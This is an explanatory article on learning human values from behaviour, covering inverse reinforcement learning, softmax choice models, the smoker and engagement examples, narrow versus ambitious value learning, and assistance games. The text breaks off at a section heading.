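# Learning hidden human values from long-run behaviour

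## How behaviour can be evidence about hidden values

Learning human values from behaviour means working out what a person cares about from a record of what she does. The problem matters for AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, because an agent needs to know what its user would count as a good result, and users cannot write down everything they care about. A computer can record behaviour, which includes actions, choices, statements and their timing, but no observer ever sees the values themselves. An agent therefore has to infer these latent values. A common method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which works backwards from actions to the goals that would explain them. IRL is one approach to value learning, the wider aim of having an AI system learn what to promote from behaviour or any other evidence.

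Suppose a commuter's phone logs that she walks to work three days in a row, although a bus runs along the same road and would be quicker. An agent that concluded from the log that she likes exercise could be wrong. She may equally dislike paying the fare, want to avoid a neighbour who catches that bus, or wrongly believe that the drivers are on strike. The log records only her walks and the times she set out, which fit all of these explanations.

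### The forward link and its inverse

A person's actions depend on her beliefs as well as her values. A commuter who loves buses will still walk if she thinks none are running. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, expresses this relationship as a function. The function takes what a person finds rewarding, how much she cares about the future, and what she expects each action to lead to, and returns the probability of each action she might take. An agent trying to learn her values needs the inverse mapping, from her actions to what she cares about.

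The agent cannot infer her values from the log alone. If it assumes that she usually picks the option she likes better, three walks are evidence that she prefers walking. If it assumes that she walks from habit without considering the bus, the same walks are very weak evidence of her preference. If it makes the odd but coherent assumption that she usually picks the option she likes less, they are evidence that she prefers the bus. Researchers call an assumption about how values produce behaviour a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every IRL algorithm needs one. They add that giving a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most algorithms use a much simpler model,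 in which people choose well, with some random error.

Beliefs make it even harder to infer values from behaviour, because a change in what someone believes can have the same effect on her actions as a change in what she wants. In the rare cases where the values are not in serious doubt, behaviour can reveal the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis servers that treats the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and estimates from the serves what the players believed about their chances with each direction of serve. The commuter's values are not known in this way, so the agent must either assume that she knows the bus timetable or find separate evidence of what she knows.

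### States, actions, rewards and discounting

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is the situation at the moment of choice, such as ten past eight on a dry Tuesday with the commuter at home and her umbrella at the office. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as walking or taking the bus. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action, such as a nine in ten chance that the bus gets her to work by half past eight. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The commuter's policy might be to walk on 80 per cent of dry mornings and 30 per cent of wet ones.

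The *reward function* represents her values formally by assigning a number to each state, action or transition, with higher numbers for those she likes more. The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed. Suppose that walking lowers her reward by 1 this year through lost comfort and raises it by 2 in ten years through better health. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the health benefit is worth $2 \times 0.95^{10}$, or about 1.2, today, so she should walk. With a factor of 0.90, it is worth about 0.7, so she should take the bus. Her reward function is the same in both cases. An observer who sees her take the bus and concludes that she cares little about her health may be wrong, because she may just give less weight to later rewards.

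Together, these pieces make up a *Markov decision process*, which is how most approaches to IRL describe the observed person's situation, according to a survey by Arora and Doshi (2021). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. This condition is hard to meet in real life. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) list things that break it, including memory, habitual plans and information that the analyst never observed. One example would be a promise the commuter made last month to walk with a colleague.

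One more quantity is needed. The value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, adds the reward it brings now to the discounted reward that the person can expect afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the expected total discounted reward from $s'$ onwards. A dull evening of study before an exam can have a negative immediate reward but a high $Q$.

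### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed actions and a behavioural model, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for a policy that achieves high reward.

The idea is older than the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists also infer preferences from choices, which they call revealed preference, and Skalse and Abate relate IRL to this work. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 statistical model of single choices to choices that unfold over time. In computer science, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given a model of its environment and measurements of its sensory inputs and of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances. The sensory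 inputs are included because they limit what the agent could have known.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for picking one. The set always includes a useless reward function that is zero everywhere, because a person who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. To avoid this, they chose a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This works badly when the person makes mistakes, because there may then be no sensible reward function under which her behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives.

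In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. Their approach applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(R) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

The prior $P(R)$ is the probability that the observer gives to reward function $R$ before seeing any behaviour. The behavioural model supplies each factor $P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$, the probability that someone with that reward function would do what the person did at time $t$. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every candidate, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Multiplying the factors together is valid only if the person's values and policy stay the same throughout the record and each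 choice depends only on the current state. These assumptions are harmless for a record of three mornings but strong for one of ten years.

### Softmax choice

The behavioural model that Ramachandran and Amir used, like much of the later literature, is *softmax* choice, also called Boltzmann choice. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

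The number $\beta$ measures how strongly a person tends to choose better options. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. Her choice probabilities depend only on the differences in value between options, so adding 10 to every option's value leaves them unchanged.

The inference works only if the agent allows for some randomness in the commuter's choices. If the agent assumed that she always does the best thing, a single bus ride on a morning like the others would reduce the probability of "she prefers walking" to zero, and no later walk could raise it again. If the agent models her choices with softmax, the ride only lowers that probability.

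There is less agreement about what the randomness represents. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see some of her reasons, such as a blister or a phone call she wants to make on the way. If those hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), her choices look exactly like softmax from outside. Ramachandran and Amir instead treat departures from the best action as errors. The difference matters for an agent trying to serve the commuter, because Thursday's bus ride could be something she wanted for reasons the agent missed, or a mistake she might be glad to have help avoiding.

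### Three walks to work

The commuter's case is simple enough to calculate by hand. The agent starts with two hypotheses. Under "values exercise", a walk is worth 1 to her and a bus ride is worth 0. Under "values time", a walk is worth 0 and a bus ride is worth 1. Today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's, so the value of each action is just its reward. The softmax strength is 1.

If she values exercise, the probability that she walks on a given morning is $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. If she values time, it is $1/(e+1)$, or about 0.27. The first number is $e \approx 2.72$ times the second, so each walk multiplies the odds in favour of exercise by $e$. With equal priors, the odds start at 1 to 1, and after three walks they are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. If she had taken the bus on Wednesday, that ride would have divided the odds by $e$, to 2.7 to 1.

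The 20 to 1 odds depend as much on the assumed strength $\beta$ as on the walks. If $\beta = 0.1$, meaning the commuter barely responds to her own preferences, the same three mornings give odds of 1.35 to 1. If $\beta = 3$, they give odds of about 8,100 to 1. The agent cannot work out which strength is right from three identical walks.

Under a third hypothesis, "values saving the fare", a walk is also worth 1 and a bus ride 0, so it predicts the walks exactly as well as "values exercise" does. With equal priors, the probabilities change as follows.

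| Walks observed | Values exercise | Values saving the fare | Values time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

Her walks quickly make "values time" unlikely, but however many she takes, they don't change the relative probability of the other two hypotheses, exercise and thrift. If the agent's prior made exercise twice as likely as thrift, exercise would still be twice as likely after a thousand walks. Later theorems show how far this kind of ambiguity extends.

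A change of circumstances can distinguish between the competing values. Suppose the city makes its buses free for a day. A commuter who cares only about the fare then has no reason to prefer either option and walks with probability 0.5, while one who values exercise still walks with probability 0.73. Each walk on a free day therefore multiplies the odds in favour of exercise by about 1.46, and eight such walks bring them to 20 to 1. This is slower than before, because indifferent people also walk half the time. The length of a record matters less here than whether it includes mornings when the competing values would lead to different choices.

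She may care about exercise, money and time. Each of these is a *facet* of her values with its own weight, and on an ordinary morning the walk's advantage is the weight of exercise plus the weight of the fare minus the weight of time. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give an advantage of 1, and so do weights of 2, 1 and 2. So a woman with the second set of weights, who cares a good deal about her time, walks just as often as a woman who cares only about exercise.

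### Matching feature counts

Hand calculation is impossible when there are thousands of states and many things to weigh. Researchers often simplify the problem by describing each state by its *features*, properties that an observer can measure, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a car journey, the features might be miles of motorway, miles of local road and the number of left turns. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used this simplification to learn taxi drivers' route preferences.

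Their method looks for a probability distribution over routes whose average feature counts equal those of the real trips: the same miles of motorway, the same number of left turns. Many distributions satisfy that condition. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out one and so adds no preference among routes beyond what the counts require. Under it, routes with equal reward are equally likely and better routes are exponentially more likely, as in softmax choice but applied to whole routes:

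$$P(\text{route}) \propto e^{\,\theta \cdot f(\text{route})}$$

Here $f$ lists the route's feature counts and $\theta$ lists their weights. The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights and computes the feature counts that the guess implies. It then raises the weight of any feature that the drivers used more than predicted, and repeats these steps until the predicted counts match the drivers' counts.

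Whether softmax applies to single actions or to whole routes can change the inferred values. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points, two of which begin along the same road. A driver who chooses action by action takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. If he chooses among whole routes, he takes each a third of the time. If a driver's log shows the first pattern, the action-by-action model implies that he is indifferent among the routes, while the whole-route model implies that he prefers the separate one by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 units of reward.

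The taxi data came from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that chose the fastest route. The learned weights therefore helped, but assuming that drivers want to save time was enough to achieve most of this accuracy. The test also measured only how well the model predicted routes, not whether it had identified the drivers' reasons for choosing them. Ziebart and colleagues supposed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and wear on the car, but the model's features were road types, speeds, lanes and turns. If the model learned a high penalty for sharp left turns, that wouldn't show whether drivers find them dangerous, stressful or slow.

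This first version suits road networks, where a turn leads with certainty to the next street. Where luck affects the outcome, it mixes the randomness of the world with the randomness of the person's choices, which creates a bias towards risky behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness of the choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL, and Rawat and Rust show that it is almost the same model as the economists' one, though derived differently. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

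### Copying a person without learning her values

An agent can learn from behaviour without inferring any values. In *imitation learning*, it trains a policy directly on pairs of states and actions, much as a program learns to label photographs from examples. It doesn't need to assume that the person chose well. An agent that imitated the commuter would walk about as often as she does. But if she moved to a city with trams and a ferry, it would have few relevant examples to imitate, whereas an estimate of how she weighs exercise against time would still apply.

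*Apprenticeship learning* aims to perform a task as well as an expert does, by the expert's own standards, though some writers use the term as another name for imitation learning. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can come close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even if it never recovers that function. If reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same feature counts earn the same total reward whatever the weights are. An apprentice that matches the expert's counts therefore does as well as the expert without knowing which features the expert cares about.

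The guarantee covers the task and the conditions in which the expert gave the demonstration. Economists have long been interested in what happens outside those conditions, because governments ask about policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour offers almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers therefore estimated what Danish car owners prefer and simulated their choices under other tax rates. The researchers found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, increase revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

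A simulation like that is only as good as the preferences that go into it, and preferences that closely fit past behaviour may still be wrong. Tran and colleagues note that a reward function that reproduces the routes drivers take today may still give wrong answers about a toll or a road closure. This matters less for a robot that only has to copy a skill. Skalse and Abate observe that the reward it infers need not be the demonstrator's real one, as long as it helps the robot learn. But an agent that is meant to find out what a person wants has to infer the real one.

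## How value learning differs from inverse reinforcement learning

What counts as the real reward function depends on what the agent is trying to learn. Suppose the commuter buys a pastry at the station most mornings. A reward function that explains her purchases will give pastries a high reward. But she tells a friend that she wants to lose weight and wishes she could walk past the stall. If she thought about it for longer, and heard from her doctor that her weight is healthy, she might decide that she would rather enjoy her breakfast and stop worrying. An agent could try to learn what explains her *choices*, what she *wants*, or what she would *endorse* on reflection.

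Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for goals that explain a person's choices, and a natural test is how well those goals predict her further behaviour. Value learning usually aims at what the person wants or would endorse, because an agent that kept giving her things she regretted would be a poor assistant. People easily confuse these aims. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) points out that work on IRL tends to treat the inferred goals as a person's "true desires". If an algorithm treats every departure from the best action as random noise, it may infer that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit really prefers to smoke.

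An IRL algorithm can also infer what people want, if its behavioural model describes how they fail to get it. But somebody has to supply that model, and in doing so decide which choices count as failures. Researchers in the wider field haven't agreed on what the target should be. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values and found that definitions of the task varied widely and were often shallow or missing.

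### Bob the smoker

An example from the AI safety literature shows how much a person's choices can differ from their values. Bob has smoked for years and would keep smoking in almost any situation an experimenter could devise. He would even refuse a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he denies that smoking harms him or feels sure he would relapse. An AI assistant could predict all this and still have good reason not to offer him cigarettes at odd moments. Holding back wouldn't impose someone else's values on Bob, because he may not value smoking either.

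Two simple hypotheses explain Bob's smoking equally well. Under "values smoking", a cigarette is worth 1 to him and going without is worth 0. Under "addicted", a cigarette leaves him worse off by 1, but a craving adds 2 to its pull at the moment of choice. The net pull is 1 either way, so with a softmax strength of 1 he smokes at about 73 per cent of opportunities. A day of free buses could help to distinguish exercise from thrift, but a tax on cigarettes can't distinguish these hypotheses, because if it lowers the pull by 0.5, both predict that he will smoke 62 per cent of the time. The treatment might distinguish them, since it would remove the craving, but Bob refuses it. His belief that he would relapse explains the refusal even if he doesn't value smoking.

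The example supports the claim that predicting behaviour is not sufficient for learning values:

1. A theory of Bob predicts perfectly if it is right about what he would do in every situation, including situations that never arise.
2. "Bob values smoking" and "Bob smokes because of an addiction and doesn't value it" can both come very close to that standard.
3. The two theories disagree about what Bob values.
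4. So a theory can predict his behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about his values.

Predicting someone's behaviour isn't necessary for knowing their values either. Bob's sister may know that he wants to be alive for his daughter's wedding without being able to predict when he will next smoke.

The second premise is the most open to objection, but testing the two theories by experiment may not settle the matter. A doctor could treat Bob without asking him and see whether he stopped smoking. He probably would, but anyone who thinks he valued smoking can say that the treatment changed his values. In practice, people decide between the theories using what they know about addiction, and nobody has found an easy way to write that knowledge down as a formal assumption.

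Some critics think the example rests on a confusion, because a preference that someone doesn't endorse is still a preference. On their view, Bob prefers to smoke but believes that he prefers not to. He dislikes what he sees in himself, so he describes the craving as something other than his real self. An algorithm that infers a preference for smoking is therefore correct, and Bob is mistaken about what he prefers.

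The usual reply is that people's decisions tend to fit their values better when they think for longer, ask experts or try out the options first. If so, an agent should give more weight to what Bob chooses after a month of thought than to what he does when someone holds out a packet. The craving may still be a preference, and deliberation can also mislead, as when a person reasons her way into the career her parents wanted for her.

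It also leaves open how to measine what someone would choose on reflection. Lyngs and colleagues explore this question in a satirical dialogue set at a technology company. One executive wants to measure usage and occasionally ask users whether they are doing what they most want to do. A colleague prefers to let users review their past activity and to minimise their regret. A third would rely on the experience of older, similar users, or on experts in living well. The other characters object that people's answers change with the wording and the moment, that people regret things without knowing how the alternative would have turned out, and that relying on outsiders may mean overruling the user. A designer who wants to go beyond choices has to pick one of these measures or find another.

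### A user with two systems

A conflict like Bob's can mislead even an agent that means well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked this out for an online platform that wants its users to be happy but observes only how long they stay. Their user has an impulsive system that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective system that looks ahead. She scrolls through a stream of items, and four numbers determine what happens:

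- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- $W$ is what she could gain in the same time by doing something else.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system is still interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item grabs the impulsive system, which then moves on to the next one before the reflective system has a say. The researchers call this the content's moreishness.

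A session has two phases. The reflective system stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. After that she would like to leave, but the impulsive system keeps her there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of those costs her $W$. Her expected utility $S$, as the reflective system judges it, and the expected session length $T$ are therefore

$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

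The reflective system also decides whether the user opens the platform. If $S$ would be negative, she stays away, and both numbers are zero.

Take $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.9$, and let the platform make its content more and more moreish.

| Moreishness $p$ | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

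The platform sees sessions almost double in length while the user loses nine tenths of the benefit. Just above $p = 0.91$ she quits altogether, which would be unexpected if the longer sessions were a sign of satisfaction.

Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If the platform leaves $p$ at 0 and improves its content so that $q$ rises to about 0.947, sessions again reach 19 items, but utility rises to 19. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these has happened. Moreish content can also raise utility. Suppose that more gripping items are also more valuable, so that $\bar v = 2 + p$. Utility then rises at first, to about 14.7 at $p = 0.68$, where sessions last 12 items. But a platform that kept maximising session length would push $p$ to about 0.95, where sessions last nearly 30 items and utility is zero.

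These figures come from a model with invented parameters, so they show what can happen, not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues also take a side in the dispute about Bob by stipulating that the reflective system's preferences are the person's actual ones. Someone who thinks impulsive preferences count equally would calculate utility differently, and the user's behaviour couldn't show which calculation was right. If the stipulation is correct, though, knowing which system made a decision helps in inferring the person's preferences. The reflective system chooses whether to come back, so return visits carry information that session length doesn't.

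### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), the same researchers, with Jens Ludwig, later argued that this mistake goes far beyond social media. They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, and physics is needed to turn that delay into a distance. Mental states must likewise be inferred from behaviour, but people who build algorithms often skip that step because behaviour seems easy to read directly. They predict the behaviour and assume that they have found the mental state behind it. An *inversion problem* is any task in which the goal involves a mental state that the data don't measure.

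In automated diagnosis, for example, developers train a program on X-rays and what radiologists said about them, then check whether it predicts what radiologists say about new ones. But hospitals want the radiologist's expertise, and what she says also depends on how tired she is. Errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift. As far as Kleinberg et al. know, none of these programs accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the doctor had been working. Training on more X-rays would make the program better at predicting what radiologists say, including what they say when they are tired.

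Their best evidence that this happens in practice comes from an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that orders users' feeds learns from their past engagement. It ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States, and from Muslim friends of Hindu users in India. This held even after the auditors controlled for users' interest in the posts, and in surveys users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. Survey answers about race are not fully reliable, since people may hide a bias. But the algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the same pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to make the bias worse. Both findings support the idea that quick and considered choices can reveal different things about the same person.

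Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, which is close to endorsed value. They accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean", but even a partial inversion can help. Eye-tracking studies showed that people tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down, and search engines improved once their designers allowed for this. Going further would require quantitative models of psychology. Psychologists can say that people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically, but an algorithm needs to know how much more to correct for it, and there is no mathematical model for most such effects.

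IRL does perform an inversion, but usually with a theory of the mind as simple as softmax choice.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much an agent needs to know about a person's values depends on what it will do for her. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two extremes in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious learner works out a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. A narrow learner works out her current subgoals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes she would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't pursue very different short-term goals to serve her deeper values.

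In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines the ambitious version more formally as an AI learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximising it. A utility function here is like a reward function, except that it can score whole histories. Shah considers this approach because people are unlikely to write down a good utility function by hand, and small errors in one can lead to bad results, but machine learning is good at picking the right hypothesis out of a vast number. An AI with the right function could also do better for people than they could do for themselves, whereas much IRL research aims only at imitation, which at best matches human performance.

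To test whether the idea works even in principle, Shah allows the learner unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including records of what a person would do if placed in a simulated world with false memories of her life. Even then, the learner needs information about which of her choices are mistakes. One commenter suggested relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go. Shah answered that this assumes people can be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go, when they could be mistaken about that too. For example, they might say they want an AI never to try to change their minds, yet be better off if it did.

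There may also be no complete utility function to find. The same commenter pointed out that a person with different life experiences would have different values, so the simulated worlds might change the values the learner is trying to measure. But Shah argues that if someone could rank every possible course of action, some utility function would make the best one optimal, and that function could serve as the target. Another commenter replied that "best" already relies on a standard that nobody knows how to spell out. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises a similar problem for the learner itself. To judge one supposedly final value against another, it seems to need a further standard, which would mean the value wasn't final. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. If he was right, the true utility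 function does not exist. These objections don't affect an agent that only predicts purchases, but they do apply to one meant to find everything a person would endorse, and Shah himself thinks such ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim.

Narrow value learning avoids much of this. Shah defines it in *What is narrow value learning?* as producing behaviour that people want in some domain, without expecting it to carry over to unfamiliar situations. People have not yet developed standards for judging situations they have never met, so a learner may have no values to find there. By this definition, plain imitation and most IRL research count as narrow value learning. A domain can be as small as what someone likes to eat or as large as their life goals.

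Christiano defends the narrow approach by arguing that subgoals cover more of what people care about than they seem to. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources, and better understand the world and their own wishes. An AI that served these aims well would leave its user in a good position to work out her deeper values later, with its help. He concedes that this might not be enough, because a sufficiently capable machine will make plans that no human would have thought of, and subgoals taken from human plans may give it little guidance. Subgoals can also stop being worth pursuing. Someone who saves dollars would stop wanting them if they no longer bought anything, but an agent that had learned only that she saves dollars would go on saving them. It would need to know what the money was for, which means inferring one value from another.

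### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the methods described so far, the person acts and the agent watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see two faults in an agent that infers a person's reward function by watching her and then adopts it as its own. The first is that if she wants coffee in the morning, the robot's goal becomes getting coffee for itself, when it should be getting coffee for her. This is easy to fix. The second, harder problem is that someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare beans or what to do if the pot boils dry. If she knows the robot is learning, she has reason to behave differently.

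Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human values. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the human's action and $a^R$ the robot's. The human teaches and the robot learns whenever doing so raises their shared reward, without either having to be told to.

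A small example shows how teaching can increase the total reward. A human and a robot make office supplies, and the reward is $\theta$ for each paperclip and $1-\theta$ for each staple. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she maximized her immediate reward, she would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. A robot that expected her to act this way would conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its best guess would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each followed by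 50 of each is worth 51, so starting with one of each is better for any $\theta$ between $41/92$, or about 0.45, and 0.5.

A robot using IRL assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them, which gives people who understand the robot a reason to act differently. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward function than expert demonstrations did. However, the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was using, and few real users would.

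A robot that ignores the possibility of teaching can even become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a human and a robot take turns to build a shape from blocks. With two blocks already stacked, the only good next move towards the shape she wants is a block at the side. For the other possible shape, an L, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. She puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the L would have done that only half the time, so the odds in favour of her shape double. If the robot first gave her shape a probability $b$, it now gives it at most

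$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This holds however rational the robot takes her to be. If $b$ starts at 0.2, it rises only to 0.33, and the robot finishes the L. The robot also finishes the L if she puts a block on top instead. Whenever $b$ starts below one third, she cannot stop the robot from finishing the L. A robot that expects her to choose informative moves infers that she would have put the block on top if she had wanted the L, so it builds the right shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a class of games in which one move can settle what the goal is. Most assistance games are outside this class, and solving them exactly takes far too much computation.

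Asking becomes rational for the same reason as teaching. A question takes a little time but can prevent a long series of mistakes. In the simulations of *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot that could ask questions made between three and four mistakes per interaction, while robots using existing methods made about 13. Some of the difference came from the new system's other improvements over the older methods.

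An assistance game changes how the agent learns $\theta$ but does not specify what $\theta$ is. The human in the game knows her own reward function, and in the original version it never changes. Bob doesn't fit this description. Suppose he believes that he wants to smoke but would think otherwise after a month without cigarettes. A robot that assumes he knows $\theta$ will learn the wrong thing from him, however well he teaches it. *The Specification Trap* credits assistance games with representing the agent's uncertainty, but objects that they still turn a description of how people behave into a standard for what an AI should do.

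### Assistance games since 2025

For years researchers could solve only toy versions of these games, with perhaps ten or twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant, which can't see the plan, helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a block-building computer game. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The successful method separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and during training a search procedure uses those predictions to try out possible moves.

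The assistant also needed a simulated human to train with. Models based on nearly optimal building predicted real players' moves badly and finished much faster than people do, while those that only imitated recorded players predicted well but built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning, using recordings of five people. With this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26 per cent of each house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper saved the partner only about four actions.

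Real players gave the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because that method is hard to apply to this game. The experiment also made the hidden goal unusually clear to each player by showing her a transparent blueprint on the screen.

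*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) presented the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. The human's preference may differ in every round. As the number of rounds $T$ grows, the average reward of the human and the assistant comes to at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The average shortfall from that 63 per cent shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree in advance on how to read sequences of the human's actions, four times as many are enough.

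The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet when the aim is to learn someone's values. The human has to follow her half of the algorithm. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, though it never sees the preference that produced it. An agent that serves a real person usually gets no such score. The human's preferences can change, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences can respond to the assistant's actions. An assistant that chooses someone's news or meals for a year could well affect what she likes.

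Developers of language models have begun to use the same division of knowledge. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested treating chat messages as moves in an assistance game, with one language model playing a user who has a task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes such training, in which the simulated user and the judge have access to the user's intent and the assistant has only the conversation. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) adds simulated beliefs and emotions, which inform the example answers that the assistant learns from. An assistant that trains with a role-playing language model may learn that model's habits and do badly with real people. The simulated user also has an intent that the judge can look up, while a real user may start the conversation before deciding what she wants.

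## What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose the agent knows exactly what a person would do in every situation that can arise in one environment, including the probability of each action. It may still be unable to tell what she values. *Partial identifiability* is the case in which several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, however much of it an observer sees. How many reward functions remain possible depends on what else the agent knows. It can rule out the most if it also knows the behavioural model, her discount factor and how likely she thinks each outcome is, but even then some ambiguity remains.

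### Potential shaping

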